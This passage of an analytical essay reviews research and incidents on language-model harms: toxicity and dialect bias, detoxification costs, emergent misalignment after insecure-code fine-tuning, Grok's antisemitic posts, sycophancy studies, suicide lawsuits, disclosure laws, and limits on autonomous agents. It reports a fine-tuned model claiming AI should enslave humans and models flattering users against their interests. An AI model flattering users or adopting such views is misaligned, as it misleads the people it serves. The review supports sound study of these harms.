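The results on toxicity were weaker. The researchers used prompts collected by Gehman and colleagues, but sampled them evenly across the range of toxicity, which makes the test harsher than usual. When they told both models to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two did about equally badly. When the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

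I think the simplest explanation is that training mainly taught the model to do as it was told. Since the contractors had put helpfulness first, the model became both more polite and more abusive on request. Later developers could train for refusal instead, as Ouyang and colleagues said they planned to, but their result is a reason not to treat obedience to the user as the whole of behavioural alignment.

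A low toxicity score can also come from bad writing. The least toxic version in the study had gone through only the first training step, imitating sample answers. Contractors ranked its output lowest, and the researchers suspected that it was writing very short or degenerate text.

InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of bias that used paired sentences. The sentences in each pair differ in whom they mention, for instance in whether a pronoun makes someone in a given job a man or a woman. An unbiased model would assign both sentences the same probability. The researchers measured this as entropy, which is 1 bit when the two probabilities are equal and falls towards 0 as the probability of one sentence approaches 1. InstructGPT's entropy was similar to GPT-3's, and it was lower, meaning more biased, when the model was instructed to be respectful.

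This measure doesn't show whether a model's preference follows the stereotype, though. A model that gives "she" a 90% probability for a nurse scores 0.47 bits, and so does a model that gives "he" 90%, although only the first follows the stereotype. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that the instructed models seemed more certain of their answers whether or not the answers were stereotyped, so some of the apparent increase in bias may just be greater certainty. We can safely conclude only that they found no improvement.

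### Prejudice that no single answer reveals

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested for a kind of bias that contractors would be unlikely to notice. They adapted a method from linguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave a language model a prompt that didn't mention race. It contained a tweet in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and an unfinished sentence about what a person who says this tends to be. They then repeated the test with the same tweet in standard American English ("I am so happy...") and compared the probabilities of words like "intelligent" and "lazy" completing the sentence.

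They tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 2,019 tweets with translations and on other tweets in each dialect that did not match in meaning. When they asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4's strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For people who merely wrote in African American English, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The covert associations were closest to the stereotypes that Americans reported in a 1933 survey, and on average they were even more negative. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general dislike of nonstandard writing could not explain the results.

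The dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. The models associated speakers of African American English with jobs like cook, soldier and guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs like professor and economist. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was the defendant's tweet, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a defendant already guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard English.

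Training with human feedback made GPT-3.5's open answers about African Americans much kinder than GPT-3's, but left the covert prejudice about where it was. Hofmann and colleagues compared the two models by rating the top adjectives from each on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). For open questions about African Americans, the average rose from about −0.2 to 1.0. (The journal article prints the first figure without its minus sign, but the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, includes it, and the reported test statistic fits the preprint better.) For speakers of the dialect, the average went from −1.1 to −1.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

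Hofmann and colleagues say that human feedback "exacerbates" the gap between open and covert prejudice. This is correct, because open prejudice fell from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 while covert prejudice did not change significantly. In their discussion, they also say that models trained with feedback show stronger covert prejudice, which this comparison does not support. The comparison also covers only two models, which may differ in other ways. Their broader evidence on model size shows that larger models handled the dialect better and showed less open prejudice but more covert prejudice.

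The study's percentages should not be read as error rates for current products, because courts don't decide cases on a single tweet and the newest model tested dates from 2023. The danger it points to is still serious. A company that tests a hiring program only by asking it about racial groups could find no bias in a program that marks applicants down for how they write.

Ratings may still be able to reduce such prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common human feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. A developer could add such examples, but only after someone suspects the prejudice. The developer could, for instance, show raters the decisions a model makes about the same applicant writing in each dialect, and reward the model when the decisions match.

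### What detoxification costs minority speakers

Dodge and colleagues confirmed the warning in "Stochastic Parrots" that filters remove minority speech from training data. Two other studies from 2021 examined how detoxification affects the models.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. One trained the model further on non-toxic comments. Two used a classifier or a second language model to steer it away from toxic words as it wrote. The last generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic. They then tested how well the model predicted harmless tweets, using perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse. With one of the steering methods, perplexity roughly doubled on tweets in White-aligned English but rose by a factor of 4.3 on tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

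Stronger detoxification widened the gap. The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. Under the strongest setting of the other steering method, the ratio approached 400. That setting is extreme, but crowdworkers also noticed a difference at ordinary settings when they compared continuations of 100 half-finished tweets. When the tweet was in African American English, they found that all the detoxified models were more likely than the original to go off topic.

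The cause was in the labels. All four methods relied on online comments that people had marked as toxic or not. Raters unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and words for minorities appear in many abusive comments because minorities are the targets. A classifier trained on those labels learns to treat the dialect and these words as signs of toxicity. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the damage also came from training on comments and testing on tweets, but that would not explain why the damage was so uneven.

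This weakens the case for post-training as well as for filters, since a reward model also learns from people's labels. If contractors misread a dialect, the reward model will reproduce their mistake over tens of thousands of answers that nobody checks. Xu and colleagues thought a speaker of African American English might have to switch to standard English to get good service from a detoxified model.

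Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, compared filtering the training data with filtering the output. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, then trained others on C4 after removing the documents that Perspective API scored as most likely to be toxic. On the measure that Gehman and colleagues had introduced, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, the results for non-toxic prompts were as follows:

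| Version | Share of C4 documents kept | Chance of a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 0.44 |
| Mild data filter | 85% | 0.28 |
| Medium data filter | 57% | 0.20 |
| Strict data filter | 22% | 0.17 |
| Standard, with output filter | 100% | 0.05 |
| Strict data filter and output filter | 22% | 0.01 |

The output filter was a classifier. When it flagged a continuation as toxic, the model generated another, up to four attempts in total. This reduced toxic output more than removing 78% of the training documents did. The data filters still had a clear effect, which further supports the 2021 paper's claim that abuse in the training text leads to abuse in the output.

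Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate the texts, and the ratings confirmed that the methods reduced toxicity. But after strong detoxification, people often disagreed with the classifier about the outputs it still flagged as toxic. A developer who keeps lowering the score at that stage may mostly be removing harmless text. Welbl and colleagues also found, as Xu and colleagues had, that the methods made models worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

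In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven data filters over samples of a 2024 web crawl and counted how often each removed a mention of a named person. The word list used to filter C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. It also removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men among people from formerly colonised countries or minorities. Two of the three toxicity classifiers showed the same pattern, while Perspective API removed about 0.1% of mentions in every group.

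Stranisci and Hardmeier's figures only partly support their conclusion that filters affect women most. Two "quality" filters, which keep pages resembling Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users had linked to, removed far more text than any of the others, and they removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women. The Reddit-based filter discarded 45% of mentions of Western men and 33% of mentions of Western women. Women made up only about 21% of the people mentioned before any filtering, so most of the imbalance was already in the crawl, as with the dialects in C4.

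The same study surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers have become less open about what they filter. Early reports that used the documentation templates Gebru and Mitchell helped design were fairly complete. Many recent ones still follow the templates but give only a sentence or two of generic description. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat this kind of test on the filters most companies now use.

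### Removing knowledge

In some cases, filtering the training data has clearly worked better than post-training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. A few hundred steps of training on harmful text can usually undo such a model's post-training.

The researchers wanted a model that had never learned certain facts about dangerous biology. They drew up a list of technical terms and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. In one version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In another, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and let the harmless ones back in. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them with multiple-choice questions on harmless biology that serves as a proxy for weapons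 knowledge.

The filtered models did badly on those questions and as well as before on everything else the researchers tested. They still did badly after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as the best post-training methods withstood. The filter used less than 1% of the computation. However, a user could still get the model to use the missing facts by pasting them into the prompt.

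This supports the paper's preference for acting early, at least where the harm comes from information the model has learned. Bender and colleagues worried about models memorising personal information and about users searching them for "dangerous knowledge". Both kinds of information consist of precise facts from a small number of documents, so filtering might work for them too, though O'Brien and colleagues tested it only on biology. But O'Brien and colleagues filtered a huge crawl with a word list and a classifier, an approach that "Stochastic Parrots" contrasted with curation. Their success suggests that a crude filter can be good enough when few people lose anything by what it removes.

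O'Brien and colleagues do not think the result carries over to abusive output. They examined models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that these were not consistently harder to corrupt than models trained on unfiltered data. They speculate that filtering affects knowledge and propensities differently, because a model can't describe a laboratory method it has never encountered but needs very little precise information to be rude.

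### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that removing toxic text from training data can even make a model harder to correct later. They trained small models, with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of text from C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from none to 25%. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic and scored the results from 0 to 100 with Perspective API.

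Before any correction, more 4chan text in training made the model more toxic, as expected. On the prompts from Gehman and colleagues, the toxicity score rose from 31 with no 4chan text to 46 with 10%. After correction, the model trained on 4chan text often scored lower than the clean one. Telling the models to be respectful left the clean model at 31 and lowered the 4chan model to 25. Li and colleagues also trained models directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. That lowered the clean model's score only to 30 and the 4chan model's to 13. Training on sample answers to imitate made much less difference, with the clean model at 28 and the 4chan model at 26.

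Their explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has room for, so it stores rare ones in overlapping directions. If toxic text is rare in training, "toxic" will overlap with unrelated concepts, and suppressing it damages them too. With more examples, the model develops a representation of toxicity that overlaps less with other concepts. Li and colleagues found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity slightly more accurately from the internal representations of the 4chan models than from those of the clean model. They then suppressed the toxicity representation as the models generated text. At the strongest setting, the toxicity score fell to 13 for the clean model and 7 for the 4chan model, but the 4chan model also lost more of its general ability to predict text.

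The benefit levelled off or reversed in most of Li and colleagues' tests once 4chan made up more than about 10% of the training data, and nobody knows whether that proportion, or the effect itself, holds for models hundreds of times larger. They also didn't test for the dialect prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found. Training on a billion words of 4chan might well make that prejudice worse while improving the toxicity score.

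The recipe also works only if the correction stays in place. A company that runs its own model can keep it there, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out and get the version that scores 46 instead of 31.

For the 2021 paper, this result challenges cleaning data more than curating it, since a team that adds a measured amount of abusive text from a known source, for a stated reason, is arguably curating. But it counts against the assumption, natural enough in 2021, that a thoughtful curator would leave such text out.

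### A few thousand bad examples

The data for post-training can be tiny by comparison, but it needs at least as much care. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responded to coding requests with insecure code and did not mention the security holes. The trained model wrote insecure code, as intended, but it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of such questions, while the original model never did.

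In a control experiment, the user explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but the training no longer had the broad effect. What the model learned apparently depended on whether the code, in context, helped a student or harmed an unsuspecting user.

No toxicity filter would have flagged those 6,000 examples, because they contain no abuse, but a person who read them alongside the requests could have seen what was wrong. This is probably the best argument from recent work for the 2021 paper's rule about collecting only what one can document, though it applies to a stage of training the paper hardly discussed. The rule is easier to follow at that stage, because a team can read 6,000 exchanges, or at least a good sample of them, but can't read the web.

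Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across test questions. They found that a model's internal response to a question before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. Earlier training therefore seems to affect where the damage appears, so developers can't treat data selection and post-training as separate problems.

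### Grok in July 2025

A model's behaviour also depends on the standing instructions its operator adds to every conversation, which can change overnight without any training. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, published a series of antisemitic posts, some of which praised Hitler. xAI apologised within days and blamed an update to the software around the bot, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. For 16 hours, outdated code had given Grok instructions to match the tone of the post it was answering, to reply like a human, and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI said these instructions led Grok to echo users' extremist posts in order to be engaging, and that the company had removed the code.

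This is xAI's own account, and the company had an interest in blaming a few lines of code instead of the model. If the account is accurate, the incident resembles what Ouyang and colleagues had seen three years earlier, when a model trained to follow instructions became more abusive than its predecessor when told to be abusive. Better training data would not have removed those lines. But the lines would not be the whole problem, since xAI's instructions didn't call for antisemitism, and post-training that fails when a model is told to be blunt is not very robust.

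xAI could have tried the new instructions on a set of hostile posts before using them in public. It could also have run every reply through a separate classifier, as Welbl and colleagues did with their output filter. Such a classifier has the faults that Xu and colleagues described, and it would sometimes block harmless posts about Jews or Muslims. But it does not read the chatbot's instructions, so it would have gone on working during those 16 hours.

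## What protects users who read intentions into fluent text

A classifier that blocks antisemitic posts isn't designed to stop a chatbot from telling a user that he was right to keep a colleague waiting out of spite. The reply may contain no slur, threat or false statement, but it can still do harm if he takes it as the opinion of someone who has thought about what he did and would have told him if it was wrong.

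### How fluent text gains authority

Bender and colleagues argue that people picture a writer behind generated text, as they do with a stranger's writing. Readers usually assume that a writer knows something about the subject, chose the words for a reason, and can be blamed for errors. These assumptions are often correct for human writing, so it deserves some trust. Generated text gets the same trust because it reads the same way. Bender and colleagues also expect generated text to increase "automation bias", people's tendency to trust an automated system over their own judgment.

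Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister and thinks it equally likely that she was right or wrong. She has a friend who tells people they were right in 90% of the cases where they were, and in 10% of the cases where they weren't. If this friend takes her side, she should raise her estimate from 50% to 90%. A chatbot also sides with people in 90% of the cases where they were right, but it does so in 51% of the cases where they were wrong. Its approval should raise her estimate only to about 64%, which is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.51). The chatbot may use exactly the words her friend used, so she can't tell from the reply how little it is worth. (Only the 51% comes from research, a 2026 study of 11 models.)

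A reviewer can find slurs in a model's output by reading single answers, and bias by comparing many. Unearned trust is harder to find this way because it depends on the reader's situation. "You did what's right for you" is kind to say to someone who has left a bad job, but bad advice for someone who has just lied to her sister.

### What flattery does to people

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common sycophancy is in 11 models, including GPT-4o, and then tested its effects on 2,405 people.

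For the first part, they collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had decided against the poster every time, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' average was about 48 points higher. (The study's summary figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", seems to be the average of 51, 47 and 48.)

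The rates for harmful acts and general advice count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. A typical model took a side in about 885 of its 3,027 replies to general questions, so the models flattered users less often overall than these percentages suggest. The Reddit result is the most convincing of the three because the forum provides an independent verdict on each case, even if its users have biases.

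Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with American participants. In two, people imagined being in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. For some of them, the researchers set the chatbot to take the user's side about as often as commercial models do, and for the others they set it not to. Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table gives the difference between people who got flattering replies and people who did not.

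| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three. Even there, people who got flattering replies were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

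There was no neutral group, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery making people more sure of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. They also measured what people said they would do after one session, not what they later did. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts in the live chat. Nobody knew who was at fault in those, so a participant who became more confident was not necessarily mistaken. Still, the study shows quite clearly that a short exchange can change how people judge their own behaviour.

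### Training on approval

Participants also preferred the model that flattered them. They rated its replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Since post-training rewards answers people rate highly, raters with the same preferences would teach a model to flatter. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably happened already.

OpenAI has described one such case. On 25 April 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. It withdrew the update within days and, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), called it "overly flattering or agreeable". The company had been trying to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive. It trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it admitted in the same post that it had "focused too much on short-term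 feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI published a longer postmortem on 2 May. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because its standard evaluations and user trials looked good. It had no test specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI concluded that it should test for problems with a model's behaviour and personality as it would for any other safety risk, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025).

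By the definition that Kenton and colleagues use, which doesn't require intent, the model may even have deceived people.

OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users adjust ChatGPT's personality. Either change could fail to reduce flattery. Cheng's participants wanted to go back to the flattering model, so a company that judges long-term satisfaction by return visits would still be rewarding flattery. If users can choose a personality, those who most like flattery can choose one that provides it.

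### Telling people that it is a machine

Telling people that a text came from a machine is the obvious protection against mistaking the machine for a person, but it didn't stop flattery from changing people's judgments in Cheng and colleagues' second experiment. The researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although an AI had written all the replies. Those who thought the advice came from an AI trusted it less, rated it lower and were less willing to return for more. But the label made no significant difference to how much the flattery changed their judgments, though the experiment can't rule out a small effect. Cheng and colleagues cite other recent work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

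In the experiment, telling participants that no person had meant the flattery did not weaken it. This is a problem for the simplest version of the argument in "Stochastic Parrots", in which flattery works because readers believe a person meant it. Bender later remarked that people attribute intention by reflex, which would explain the result, since a reflex can persist even when people know better. But the content may also be persuasive by itself. A reply that lists reasons why a quarrel wasn't your fault gives you those reasons whoever wrote it. The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it did not measure whether participants felt that the adviser meant what it said.

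Flattery had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. Many participants also described flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when the models had only repeated the user's own view. The important mistake here may therefore be believing that the adviser is impartial. A notice that says "you are talking to an AI" does not correct this belief, and could reinforce it in people who think of machines as neutral.

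A more useful notice might tell users how often the system sides with people whom others judge to be in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues suggest warnings about sycophancy and lessons in how AI works, but tested neither.

### Limits on human-like personas

Developers can also make a chatbot seem less like a person, for instance by removing its jokes, expressions of feeling and claims to care about the user. In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Replies that told participants they were right did about as much harm in either style, with no significant difference in how participants judged themselves or in their willingness to make amends.

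In 2024, Bender and three colleagues, led by Nanna Inie, tested whether people trust AI products more when they are described in human-like terms. They showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious products, some of which used such terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described that way.

Both experiments tested brief encounters, so they cannot show what happens when someone talks every evening for months to a character that remembers his day and says it missed him. Such a character gives a lonely user reasons to return that are unrelated to the quality of its advice, and it may replace people who would sometimes disagree with him. The case for limiting personas rests mainly on these long relationships, especially with children, but there is much less experimental evidence about them. The 2021 paper drew a "bright line" around believable imitations of people, which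 gave developers a reason to study such effects before releasing a product.

### Deaths and lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege in their complaint that ChatGPT made him emotionally dependent, gave him instructions for self-harm and lacked adequate safeguards, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026).

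OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company also blames his "misuse", because its terms of service forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act.

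Both sides agree that Adam talked to ChatGPT about suicide. They disagree about how to interpret the conversations, and the full logs are sealed. Even if OpenAI's count is accurate, it doesn't refute the complaint, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and undermine that advice in the next. Harmful replies also would not prove that ChatGPT caused the death of someone who was already at risk. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable over long conversations like Adam's.

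A judge agreed in early 2026 to coordinate the Raine case with 11 others in San Francisco. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) describes all 12 as wrongful death suits. However, The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) shows that the plaintiffs' motion identified only five such claims among the eight cases it discussed. Three of the five people who died were adults. Other plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused psychological harm by reinforcing delusions, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

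By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers told the court that the number could reach 50 or more. In *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, Swift (2026) expected the litigation to last for years. No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths.

The best-known suit against Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, concerns a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died in 2024. His mother alleged that he had become obsessed with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including some against Google as a provider of the technology. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy, so the ruling did not determine what caused the boy's death. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026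 to settle her case and several others, so no jury will test the evidence. Character.AI had already stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

State governments have since sued OpenAI as well, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) notes that each of the eight sued in its own courts, which may reach different conclusions. These are still allegations. OpenAI has admitted that it released a sycophantic update, but not that it meant to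 make people dependent.

### Crisis responses

The suits also raise the question of what a chatbot should do when someone mentions suicide. A developer can train the model to respond with care and point to a helpline. It can also run a separate program that monitors the conversation and shows the helpline, alerts a human reviewer, or contacts a parent.

Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November, citing a test by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. The testers gave ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 18, more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. In 25% of cases it offered no hotline, named professional or general medical resource, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). This figure comes from a complaint, and the testers chose the prompts, so it isn't the failure rate for real conversations.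 But a program that adds a helpline whenever it detects a crisis should miss far fewer than a quarter of clear cases.

Crisis responses also come late. A user may spend weeks reading in a chatbot's replies that nobody else understands him before he writes anything that triggers one.

### The rules in force

California's SB 243, which has applied since 1 January 2026, covers "companion chatbots" that give human-like responses and can meet a person's social needs over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it isn't one. Operators must also have a published protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind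 them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or suggestions for that user. People injured by a violation can sue.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 went further than California's law. It would have required services to tell users they were dealing with an AI, show a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over when a user spoke of suicide. It would also have forbidden companies to encourage self-harm, manipulate users emotionally or design a service to make people dependent on it. A rule against dependence addresses long relationships with an AI, which a disclosure notice does not, though a regulator would have trouble proving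 a company's intent.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. The 2026 amendments postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They changed Article 50 less, giving providers of systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking output.

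Like the watermarks that "Stochastic Parrots" proposed, these marks can help a teacher judge whether a student wrote an essay. They do little for someone who asks ChatGPT about a quarrel, because she already knows that a model wrote the reply.

| Measure | Which rules include it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that the system is an AI | California, China's draft, EU | The product |
| Reminders during long sessions | California (for minors), China's draft | The product |
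| Marking generated text | EU | The product, or how the software picks words |
| Referring people in crisis to help | California, China's draft | Either |
| Preventing replies that encourage self-harm | California, China's draft | The model's behaviour, or a filter on it |
| Avoiding emotional manipulation and dependence | China's draft | Both |

Most of these measures control the product around the model. A company can add a notice or a timer without changing the model's replies, whether those replies are flattering or candid. The rules about self-harm, however, require behavioural alignment, because the company must control the replies themselves, whether by training or by filtering.

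SB 243 and Article 50 do not mention flattery. Their disclosure duties depend on whether people might mistake the system for a human, but Cheng's participants changed their judgments even when they knew the replies came from an AI. To protect such users, a developer would have to change the replies, for example by rewarding a model for telling people when they are probably wrong. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require companies to test, before release, how often a model sides with users. The Reddit posts from their study could serve as a first version of this test, although a model trained to pass it might learn to disagree with people in Reddit posts and still flatter other users.

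## The objection that responsibility lies with companies and not with models

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" also want laws that control what AI companies do. But they have presented such laws as an alternative to worrying about powerful machine minds, and critics who share their concerns have raised several objections to alignment. If these objections are right, the harms in the 2021 paper may be a reason to regulate companies but not to align models.

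### The statement on the pause letter

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. Three days later, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", replied on the website of the DAIR Institute.

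They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They called the risks from "powerful digital minds" hypothetical. In their view, these risks are the focus of longtermism, a school of thought that gives great moral weight to the far future, and which they consider a dangerous ideology because it ignores the harm that AI systems do today. They listed three kinds of harm that the letter did not address:

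- Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a few.
- Synthetic media reproduce oppression and damage the sources people rely on for information.
- A small number of people are gaining power, which makes social inequality worse.

They also argued that describing these systems as minds leads people to trust them uncritically and to blame the wrong party. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They thought builders should have to disclose their training data and model architectures, and should answer for what their products output. They wanted the people most affected to have a say in such decisions, such as artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering the systems' output. They did not want to leave the decisions to academics, many of whom they thought depended on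 Silicon Valley's money.

### Mitchell on data and autonomous agents

Mitchell has since argued that present harms and catastrophic risks have much the same remedies. In *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitchell (2024) described a system she had worked on in 2015. When she gave it photographs of a huge explosion at an oil storage terminal that had wounded dozens of people, it commented on how great the explosion was, because the captions it had learned from were too cheerful.

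She argues from cases like this that developers who know what is in the training data can often predict what the model will do. A model trained on pictures of children can probably generate pictures of children. She thinks a system is most likely to activate weapons while giving deceptive explanations if its training data contain something similar. She therefore wants researchers to vary the data under controlled conditions, increase the size of the model in steps, and record how its behaviour changes. She believes "the solutions are largely the same" for present harms and existential risk, although people disagree about which should come first.

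The experiments on filtering dangerous biology out of training data support Mitchell, since models that had never seen the facts could not supply them. Betley's experiment is harder to reconcile with her view, because nobody searching the model's training examples of insecure code for similar statements could have predicted that it would talk about enslaving humans. But Betley's team discovered the effect by changing the training data and testing the result, which is the kind of research Mitchell wants governments to fund.

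Mitchell also wants companies to investigate foreseeable harms before they build a system, and to use the findings to decide whether to develop or release it at all. She suggests the law could require companies to show certain results, such as fair performance across protected groups, without prescribing how to achieve them.

The following year, she and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued against giving AI systems complete control over their own operation. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, divide systems into five levels according to what the model decides:

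| Level | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next |
| Router | Which of the program's existing paths to follow |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

At the first four levels, developers control the code the system can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. A system that writes and runs its own code without preset limits could create a security breach its developers never foresaw. Mitchell and her colleagues also worry that individually safe actions could combine to cause harm, and compare this to the story of the paperclip machine. They call for reliable ways for people to override agents and to verify that agents can't bypass human limits.

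They make these demands while saying that AI agents are not known to have mental states, so Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", evidently thinks a system without a mind may need strict control. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, she says that agents most need innovation in guardrails and security.

Mitchell and colleagues drew on earlier research, news reports and companies' descriptions of their products. They did not count accidents at each level of autonomy, so their claim that risk rises with it is based on reasoning about how the systems work. The later break-in at Hugging Face, their employer when they wrote the paper, is a good example of that risk.

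### Withholding general text generators

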